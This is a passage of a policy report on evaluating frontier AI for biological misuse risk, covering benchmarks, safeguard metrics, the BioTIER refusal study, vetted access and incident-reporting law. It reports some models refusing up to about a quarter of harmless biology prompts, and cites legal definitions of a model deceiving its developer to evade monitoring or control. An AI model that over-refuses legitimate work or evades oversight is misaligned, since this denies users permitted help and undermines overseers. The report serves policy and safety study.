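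Evaluators accept much of this criticism. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests, but acknowledges that the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk is still an open question. If the link proves weak, all five companies will have relied on the same flawed evidence.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can help evaluators deal with saturated benchmarks. It estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* and found that many tasks no longer provided information, but a set of hard ones still did. Recent models had improved mostly on those hard tasks, which are also the ones linked in theory to real-world danger. An evaluator can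 therefore drop the uninformative questions and keep the rest. This improves the measurement of ability, but the link to danger is still theoretical.

### How SecureBio protects its tests

A test also loses its value if a developer trains a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shows to nobody and compares each model's scores on the private and shared sets. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, it may have been trained on them. SecureBio also puts distinctive markers in its files to detect leaks, withholds the solutions from developers, and reports only overall scores so that nobody can tune a model to particular tasks. Its contracts forbid training on any part of the tests.

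If SecureBio considers its access to a model too limited to judge a danger, it says so in its public report. When developers pay for testing, as some do, SecureBio discloses the payments and does not let them depend on the findings. These rules follow and extend the AEF-1 standard, which SecureBio helped to write. They do more to protect individual results than to protect the choice of what to test.

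### Why biological AI models need different tests

Question sets do not suit models that produce sequences or structures instead of ordinary language, so evaluators have to test the models' predictions and designs directly. To test for immune escape, for example, an evaluator can compare a model's predictions with laboratory measurements that it did not see in training. The sensible baseline is the best tool already available, because people without one could not make the prediction by searching the internet.

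A close match does not show that a new design would work. Undesired outputs are also harder to recognise in biological sequences than in a chatbot's answers, because a reader cannot judge a string of genetic letters by eye and screening software can miss a redesigned protein. Evaluators should test modified versions of open models too, because further training restored some abilities that Evo 2's makers had tried to leave out.

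Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers from several universities, including Johns Hopkins, Oxford and Stanford, have warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. The researchers said this would be unacceptable in other areas of the life sciences.

Testing general-purpose models and biological AI tools separately is no longer enough. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, general-purpose agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work themselves, whereas earlier chatbots only explained how to use the tools. That gives more people access to the tools and lets experts try far more designs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio have also built ReproBAIT to test whether agents can rebuild such tools. As AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*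 (2026) explains, some developers withhold part of the information about a tool to limit misuse. Evaluators of a general-purpose model may therefore need to find out which biological tools the model can operate or rebuild, and test them in combination.

Laboratories run by AI agents raise the question of accidents. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which agents turn ordinary requests into experiments with DNA and operate the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in after a few equipment failures. Turner notes that the published work does not show that novices could use the system for anything dangerous, or measure how much it would help them.

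The laboratory error test case needs a different kind of measurement. Question sets, agent tasks and trials all score finished work, so an agent that completed an experiment carelessly could still earn full marks. To assess the risk of an accidental release, an evaluator would have to count errors and near misses over many runs with harmless material, and record whether the agent stopped when something went wrong.

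## Measuring how well safeguards work

Most users reach a model only through its safeguards, so evaluators have to test those as well as the model's underlying abilities. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates four things an evaluation can assess: an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI access on human performance. Assessing each one supports different conclusions. For example, a filter that blocks nearly every dangerous prompt in a test works well on those prompts, but the model behind it may still be dangerous.

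### Kinds of safeguard

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards by what they do: limit a model's abilities, shape its responses, detect harmful use or control access. Five common kinds need different tests:

| Safeguard | How it works | What a test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of training data | The developer leaves hazardous material out before training | Whether the model lacks the dangerous ability, and how much useful biology it has lost |
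| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests | How often the model itself declines dangerous and harmless prompts, with no filters running |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate software checks prompts and answers and blocks some of them | How many dangerous and harmless prompts or answers the filter blocks |
| Vetted access | The developer offers some abilities only to people it has checked | How often the checks admit the wrong people or turn away the right ones |
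| Monitoring | Software and staff look for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over time | How many staged cases of misuse they find, how quickly, and how many innocent users they investigate |

Each kind of safeguard has a weakness. Developers find it hard to remove all the dangerous material from training data without also removing knowledge that helps with vaccines, and a model may still infer something dangerous from data that looked harmless. Refusal training changes how a model behaves but does not remove its underlying abilities. Filters can block legitimate questions. Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single prompt would, but the Frontier Model Forum says it is difficult to define suspicious behaviour without invading privacy or flagging ordinary research.

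Developers combine several safeguards, which helps most when they fail independently. Suppose two safeguards each miss 5% of dangerous requests. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.25% of the requests get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 5% still do. Testing each safeguard separately cannot distinguish these cases, so evaluators also need to test the whole system.

A test of the whole system has the opposite drawback, since it may not show which safeguard stopped a request. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) presents a method that records whether the model's provider refused the request or a later control changed a helpful draft. The researchers also measure how much useful performance remains. They do not claim that the safeguards reduce biological risk, because that would require evidence about what people do with the answers.

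### Catch rate, false-positive rate and robustness

Three measures describe how well a safeguard works:

- The **catch rate** is the share of harmful prompts that it stops.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly stops.
- **Robustness** is how well it keeps working when people deliberately try to get past it.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million prompts, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful prompts and misses 5, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless prompts. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct.

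Although the filter has a high catch rate and a low false-positive rate, most of its flags are wrong because harmful prompts are so rare. If each prompt came from a different person, a developer that suspended everyone the filter flagged would suspend about 105 harmless users for every harmful one. A perfect catch rate would add only five correct flags. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would help much more, raising the share of correct flags to about 9%.

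All these figures also depend on what counts as harmful. Suppose a second evaluator uses a broader definition that includes detailed questions about dual-use virology. Another 5,000 prompts now count as harmful, and the filter had already flagged 4,000 of them. The filter and the prompts are the same as before, but the results are not:

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 100 | 5,100 |
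| Harmful prompts caught | 95 | 4,095 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 5 | 1,005 |
| Catch rate | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | About 10,000 | About 6,000 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 41% |

Two companies with identical filters could publish these two sets of results without either making a mistake, and a reader might conclude that one filter was stricter and the other more accurate.

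The definition matters just as much when developers filter training data. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) reports a test of three filtering levels on CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research. The loosest level removed 0.46% of the records, the middle one 20.87% and the strictest 70.40%. These figures don't measure how much of the removed material was dangerous.

Anthropic faced the problem of false positives with Claude Fable 5. In August 2026, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In the invented example with the narrow definition, a cut of that size would leave about 1,500 flags. If the filter still caught all 95 harmful prompts, about 1 flag in 16 would be correct. A developer would have to publish the catch rate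 before and after such a change, because readers can't tell from the number of blocks alone whether a filter has become more accurate or simply more lenient.

Robustness requires a different test because a filter may catch 95% of ordinary harmful prompts but far fewer of those written to evade it. Red-teaming suits this purpose because, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, it emphasizes testing safeguards under attack more than benchmarks do. In *A Biosecurity Agent*, additional safety training reduced the attack success rate from 59.7% to 3.0%. That result applies only to the attacks tested, and people may invent others.

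### BioTIER

In July 2026, SecureBio published a benchmark that measures both missed dangers and unnecessary refusals. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort its 542 prompts into three tiers:

| Tier | Content | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens | 249 | Nobody except specially vetted evaluators |
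| Biomedical DURC | Dual-use research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of virus engineering | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, including general or well-known facts about risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed unanimous approval. The team then checked for gaps and wrote more prompts to fill them. The prompts cover viruses, bacteria, toxins, prions, fungi and parasites, and they vary in tone, length and detail so that a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words. Labels mark the prompts about listed agents, so a developer can connect the results to control lists. Several AI companies helped pay for the work, but Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no part in designing it.

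The researchers tested 52 models from ten developers and gave each model every prompt ten times. They counted a response as an answer if it contained the substance of what the user had asked for, even if it came with warnings. Three AI models judged each response by majority vote, unless the service had already blocked the request.

Refusal rates for the two restricted tiers combined ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, and eight Claude models exceeded 90%. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest rate, at 47.1%.

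Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest figure of all, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Strict models therefore did tend to refuse too much, mostly on harmless questions close to dangerous topics. But this trade-off is not fixed, as the researchers found when they retested four models in July:

| Model | Restricted prompts refused, first test | Restricted prompts refused, July |
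|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

All four answered nearly the same share of harmless prompts as before, so Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter with almost no effect on ordinary users. None of its refusals in the first test came from the service around the model, but almost all of its refusals in July did. Google could therefore change the result without retraining the model, so a score from before release may be out of date within weeks.

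Averages can also hide a serious gap. One topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted prompts that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic.

The combined score also depends on who the user is assumed to be. A model that refused every Catastrophe Avoidance prompt and answered every Biomedical DURC prompt would score only 63%, even though SecureBio thinks a model should treat a verified scientist this way. Developers and readers therefore need separate scores for the two tiers.

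BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts are too few to measure the very low false-positive rates that a popular chatbot needs. If a model wrongly refused 1% of such prompts at random, it would still have about a one-in-four chance of answering all 144. Across 10 million harmless prompts, the same error rate would block 100,000. BioTIER's harmless prompts are probably harder than everyday ones, since many are deliberately close to the boundary with harmful ones, but a developer would still need a much larger sample of ordinary use.

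Marshall and colleagues did not test long conversations, languages other than English or deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, so BioTIER measures the catch rate but not robustness. They also did not score whether the answers were correct. One company's strict safeguards may do little to reduce marginal risk if an attacker could get equally good help elsewhere, and the most permissive model tested answered about 95% of the restricted prompts.

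BioTIER's tiers fit some of the five test cases better than others. Textbook facts about a listed pathogen belong in the harmless tier. Help with a routine procedure could be harmless or restricted, depending on whether the technique is general molecular biology or specific to work with viruses. BioTIER can't assess a biological AI model that predicts immune escape, because it doesn't answer in ordinary language. A refusal test would also miss the laboratory error, since the user has asked for nothing harmful and the relevant safeguard is a way to stop the equipment.

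### A proposed common standard

Without an agreed standard, governments and companies have had to judge safeguards case by case. When Anthropic released Fable to the public, some people feared that users could get past its safeguards. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, government officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, proposes a more regular process. It makes seven recommendations to developers:

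1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and the false-positive rate on harmless prompts.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do when they succeed.
3. Report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, not once for the whole model.
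4. Specify how safeguards must become stronger as a model's biological uplift increases within a capability tier.
5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings.
6. Introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other forms of oversight when those programmes relax the restrictions on a model.

A deployment configuration is a particular way of offering a model, with its own tools, users and safeguards. The same model might be available through a public chatbot, a service for software developers and a programme for approved scientists. In SecureBio's first tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, refusals in the test on DNA orders depended almost entirely on whether the classifiers were running, so no single refusal rate could describe the model.

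GovAI's fourth recommendation is that developers strengthen safeguards gradually instead of waiting for the next capability threshold. A model that barely crosses a threshold and one that far exceeds it may be in the same tier, although the second could do more harm if its safeguards failed.

GovAI thinks current evaluations concentrate too much on safeguards in the model itself. It outlines a way to assess the rest of the system, including access controls and monitoring, and to combine the results into "safeguard levels". An evaluator could use these levels to judge whether a deployment is adequately protected against different attackers, since safeguards that would stop a novice might not stop a well-funded team. The framework is preliminary, and GovAI only sketches how the levels would work.

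Combining results would make deployments easier to compare, but a single level could hide a gap like the one on BioTIER's unnamed topic. Evaluators would still need the separate results from the first recommendation. They would also need to agree on which prompts are harmful, because even in a standard report, two catch rates aren't comparable if each company uses its own definition.

### Why biological AI models are harder to protect

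Most biological AI models have no known safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, including the leading general-purpose language models. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard. The share was 95% among the language models and 1.4% among the rest.

Epoch AI used AI to extract most of this information from research papers. It checked by hand every model it listed as having safeguards but did not check most of the others, so it may have missed some that have them. Such errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference. A model without safeguards is not necessarily dangerous. According to Hanke and colleagues, most biological AI models so far pose no substantial risk.

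Openness is a major obstacle to safeguarding models. About 23% of the models in Epoch AI's database have open weights, and only 3.8% are available solely through an interface that the developer controls. Chan and colleagues point out that monitoring and output screening stop working once the weights are public. Excluding dangerous data from training offers some protection, but later training can weaken it.

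Safeguards that work for chatbots are also hard to transfer to biology-specific models. Among the few such models with safeguards, only 6% filtered inputs or outputs during use, according to Epoch AI. The Frontier Model Forum notes that dangerous outputs are hard to define for these models. Hanke and colleagues add that the models differ so much in abilities and design that a safeguard for one may not suit another. Developers usually choose safeguards case by case, and nobody outside the project checks whether they work. Many developers are academics without the money or staff to build and test them.

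AI agents make safeguards harder to evaluate. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough when an agent operates the tools. The Forum recommends coordinating safeguards across the model, the agent software, the tools and the service that hosts them. Monitoring also has to cover the agent's use of tools, code and data, because its conversation with the user may show no sign of danger. An evaluator who tests only whether the chatbot refuses requests could miss weaknesses in these other safeguards.

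### Blocked research and vetted access

Scientists object that blunt restrictions can block useful work. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, reports that many developers of these tools consider strict controls excessive for risks they see as small and poorly defined. The tools could help with vaccines, farming and new medicines. Restricting data could also slow beneficial work, because biologists already have far less data than the developers of language models.

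Some protein designers argue that a computer design is not a hazard until someone makes it. They would put more effort into screening DNA orders. Rivera accepts that a design cannot hurt anyone by itself, and that scientists may now have to test many designs to find one that works. But better tools could soon reduce the amount of testing, and identifying a threat at the design stage would be safer than waiting for someone to build it.

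Vetted access is the main proposal for protecting the public without blocking scientists. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a filter with no information about the user will refuse some researchers and answer some attackers, because both can ask the same question. Users can claim to be anyone in a prompt, so the paper proposes checking facts that are harder to fake, such as identity or employer. A model could then answer a dual-use question from a verified virologist but refuse the same question from an anonymous user.

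Vetted access would improve the results in the filter example if many of the 10,000 false flags came from scientists whom the developer could verify. It would do less for students, independent researchers and people at institutions the developer does not recognise. Rivera thinks many of the academic groups that make biological design tools could not afford vetting, and that controlled access would make it harder for other scientists to improve the tools. Without a clear account of the threats, developers also can't decide which tools need such controls or who should qualify. Rivera concludes that vetted access is probably not the best approach for current biological design tools, but that more advanced ones may need it soon.

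Vetted access can also let in the wrong people. Marshall and colleagues warn that approved users may share their credentials, impostors may pass the checks, and institutions may differ in how well they supervise their staff. An even harder problem is that a developer can verify who someone is but not what they intend to do, so a real scientist at a real laboratory could misuse the access.

Anthropic stopped five cases of possible weapons-related use of Claude. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the people it blocked were scientists, and some might have passed a check based only on scientific credentials. Gounder (2026) stresses in *Anthropic report* that the company acted voluntarily and that the law offers no comparable protection.

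Hanke and colleagues suggest keeping models and data that people could copy in trusted research environments, which some health researchers already use. Scientists run their code inside a closed system, and its custodians review the results before anything leaves. This limits what an approved user can take away, but the system needs funding and reviewers.

Approved users therefore still need monitoring. The five cases show that monitoring can catch suspicious work, but not what share it catches, because nobody knows how many similar cases Anthropic missed. A developer could estimate that share by having trusted testers imitate suspicious users, without telling the monitoring staff which accounts belong to the testers.

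## What must be reported, and to whom

Once the tests are over, a developer may hold findings that regulators, other companies or the public need. Four kinds of finding could call for a report:

- an evaluation result, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's score of about 61% on practical virology;
- the crossing of a capability threshold, such as Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached CB-1;
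- a safeguard failure without harm, such as a user who gets past a filter and receives hazardous instructions but never acts on them;
- an event that causes harm, such as an illness from a pathogen that someone made with a model's help.

The main laws on advanced AI contain detailed rules on evaluation results and harmful events, but very little on threshold crossings or on safeguards that fail without hurting anyone.

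### Which laws are in force

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026.

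A developer can comply with the Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies.

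California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The governor signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but thought the original bill was not specific enough, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers can already register with the state. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state's attorney general has set up a unit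 to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, the third by a state, which takes effect in 2027.

### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policies, gives the definition. The term covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

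- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's definition has the same figures and the same three kinds of conduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Neither law covers a model below that threshold, even one with extensive knowledge of biology.

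The state law's figure of 50 people is half the minimum in Gupta and colleagues' uplift study, and far below the comparison with COVID-19 in Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2. A toxin could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under state law without coming near CB-2.

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition includes no casualty figure. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mentions biological weapons and the lowering of barriers to making them.

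Under all these definitions, the developer makes the first judgement about a biological finding. It decides whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" and whether an answer amounts to "expert-level" help. It also sets its own capability thresholds, since SB 53 requires a large developer only to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses them. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) uses slightly stronger wording, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same subjects. In either state, a developer could set a very high threshold and truthfully report that its model is below it.

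SB 53 limits this freedom in one way. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If a developer ignored an evaluator's warning, that warning could be evidence that a reassuring statement was unreasonable.

California also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion resembles the one for published information in export law. It clearly covers textbook facts, but it is harder to apply when a model combines ten papers into one clear set of instructions, because public sources may not contain the information in that form.

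### Evaluation results

EU officials receive much more detail than the public does. Under the Code, a developer prepares a Model Report for the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, the report must include:

- a detailed argument that the systemic risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
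- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with the methods, scoring and any human baselines;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using one.

The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the developer has some say in how much to publish.

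California's law requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The law does not require the report to give the number of questions, the human baseline or the version of the model that evaluators tested. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

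The AI Office can check a developer's reasoning against the underlying results, but California's officials have no comparable right to see the results behind a published summary.

### Threshold crossings

None of these laws sets a deadline for reporting that a model has crossed a biological capability threshold. Suppose a developer discovers in March that an unreleased model can help novices make a known weapon, and plans to release it in September. California would not require the developer to disclose the discovery to the public until September. Sharing the model with outside evaluators would not make disclosure due sooner, because SB 53 does not count access for evaluation as deployment.

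State officials might learn of a risk earlier if the company's own staff use the model. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. New York will have a similar duty, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. These summaries are confidential.

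In the EU, the AI Office would normally see the finding in the Model Report in September. Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. This estimate gives officials some warning but does not confirm that such a model exists. The Act separately requires a developer to notify the Commission that a model qualifies as having systemic risk, but computing power alone can trigger that notice.

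A developer might reasonably want time to confirm a result before reporting it, since judging whether a model has crossed a threshold often depends on several uncertain tests. But officials could use early notice to prepare defences, and a deadline could run from the company's final decision that the model has crossed the threshold rather than from the first worrying score.

### Safeguard failures without harm

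SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A user getting past a biology filter is therefore not a reportable incident unless harm follows.

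The wording may even exclude an attack that a developer discovers before anyone is harmed. Both states require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But if someone has used a model to make a pathogen and has not yet released it, the event may not meet the definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed. A responsible company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to, but a rule meant for emergencies should not depend on whether someone has already fallen ill.

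The EU Code goes further by covering near misses. If a serious incident or near miss has "materially undermined" the developer's argument that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer must update its Model Report within a reasonable time. It must then give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it internally. The developer still judges whether its argument has been materially undermined.

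US research policy is stricter about work with biological agents. Federally funded researchers have 24 hours to report a project that may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, even if no one is hurt. AI developers could object that filters fail far more often than experiments go wrong. The filter in the earlier invented example missed five of 100 harmful prompts, and officials would learn little from a separate report on each. A more useful rule would require developers to report failures that expose a whole category of dangerous answers, such as the missing refusals that SecureBio found in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. No state incident rule would have required a report of that problem.

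### Events that cause harm

| | EU Code | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 72 hours |
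| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| What becomes public | No automatic publication | Reports are exempt from public-records law, but officials publish anonymised totals each year | Reports are exempt from public-records law |

California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

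The deadlines start at different moments. A signatory to the EU Code counts from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement, and must report even if it only suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means it cannot gain time by putting off a formal decision.

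Any such deadline is difficult to apply to biological harm because doctors may take weeks to recognise an unusual outbreak, and investigators may take much longer to learn that an attacker used a chatbot. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases.

Whether an event must be reported also depends on its size. If someone used a model to make a toxin that killed one person, a signatory to the EU Code would have ten days to report the death. In California, the death would probably not have to be reported, because a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 people.

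The EU Code also requires more detail than California does. California's form requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Under the EU Code, the first report must also include the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days after the incident is resolved, a final report with an analysis of the causes and any safeguards that failed.

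EU guidance on what counts as a serious incident is less complete, because draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. However, the Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

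### What STREAM asks developers to publish

The laws give developers so much freedom over the content of public reports that voluntary standards matter a great deal. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and scored, how the model's abilities were drawn out, the model's performance, the baseline, and how the results were interpreted.

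A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting the minimum, and nothing otherwise. The model report itself must contain the information, so a human baseline that appears only in someone else's paper does not count.

The invented entries below describe the same test of written laboratory troubleshooting. They cover only some of the criteria.

| What readers need to know | Incomplete entry | Complete entry |
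|---|---|---|
| Ability and threat | "We tested biological knowledge." | "The test measures written advice on failed virology experiments, which could help novices make a known virus. It does not measure manual skill." |
| Meaning of the score | Not stated | "Before testing, we decided that a score below 30% would be strong evidence against this ability. A higher score would require further tests." |
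| Test and marking | "Experts wrote the questions." | "We used all 100 questions. Each required every correct option, and two virologists checked the answers independently." |
| Model version | "We tested the new model." | "We tested the final version with refusal training and filters removed." |
| Result | "The model performed moderately." | "The average over ten runs was 45%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 50%." |
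| Baseline | "Experts did better on some questions." | "Twelve virologists with internet access averaged 35%." |
| Conclusion | "The risk is acceptable." | "We cannot rule out this ability, so we will apply stronger safeguards." |

Even if every statement in the incomplete entry were true, a reader could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or its filters had blocked the answers. The reader also would not know that the model had outscored the experts overall.

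STREAM measures the quality of a report, not the safety of a model. A company could earn full marks for describing a badly designed test, as long as the report gave readers enough information to see the flaws. The first version is also insufficient for reporting on red-teaming or trials with people, which provide much of the evidence on uplift.

### Public, restricted and private information

STREAM allows developers to withhold sensitive details from the public if they give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, whose statement then appears in the report. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out in more detail what to withhold. It divides information into three tiers:

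| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation, general information on how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for controlling the risk, such as the developer and, when appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, training data, private datasets |

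An item can move between tiers depending on the result. For example, the name of a tested model is normally public, but evaluators might withhold it if the model had a serious unfixed weakness. They could share details of the weakness more widely once it was fixed or after a set period, such as 12 months.

The Forum's tiers and STREAM agree on most of what to publish, including a redacted example question and the human baseline. They differ most on what to publish about how testers drew out a model's abilities. STREAM requires enough detail for readers to interpret the result, while the Forum keeps even general information on model enhancements within trusted networks. The Forum's experts disagreed about this, and many wanted to publish that information. A developer could satisfy both by publishing the number of hours spent and the general approach, and giving the rest to a third party.

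### How much secrecy the danger justifies

The Frontier Model Forum is concerned about two dangers from openness. One is an information hazard, such as revealing a way past a safeguard. The other is an attention hazard, which tells an attacker where to look, for example by revealing that one model is unusually good at a dangerous task. Even a report with no technical detail can create an attention hazard.

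McCaslin and colleagues warn against trusting companies to judge themselves. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Publication also helps other researchers find mistakes in tests that companies often run under great time pressure.

Most of the details that readers need would not help an attacker, so these concerns conflict less than they seem to. An attacker would learn nothing about how to make a weapon from the number of questions, the error range, the baseline or the state of the filters. Developers can fairly withhold specific methods and unfixed weaknesses, but information hazards do not justify claiming that a model is safe without explaining why.

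Some experts cited by the Forum want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. When a model has such an ability, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. This is a sensible precaution, but the public would know least about the most dangerous models, so someone outside the company must see the full evidence. The AI Office can do this for models on the EU market. In the United States, full access depends mainly on voluntary agreements, and export rules can restrict sharing the evidence with foreign specialists.

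### GovAI's priorities for the EU

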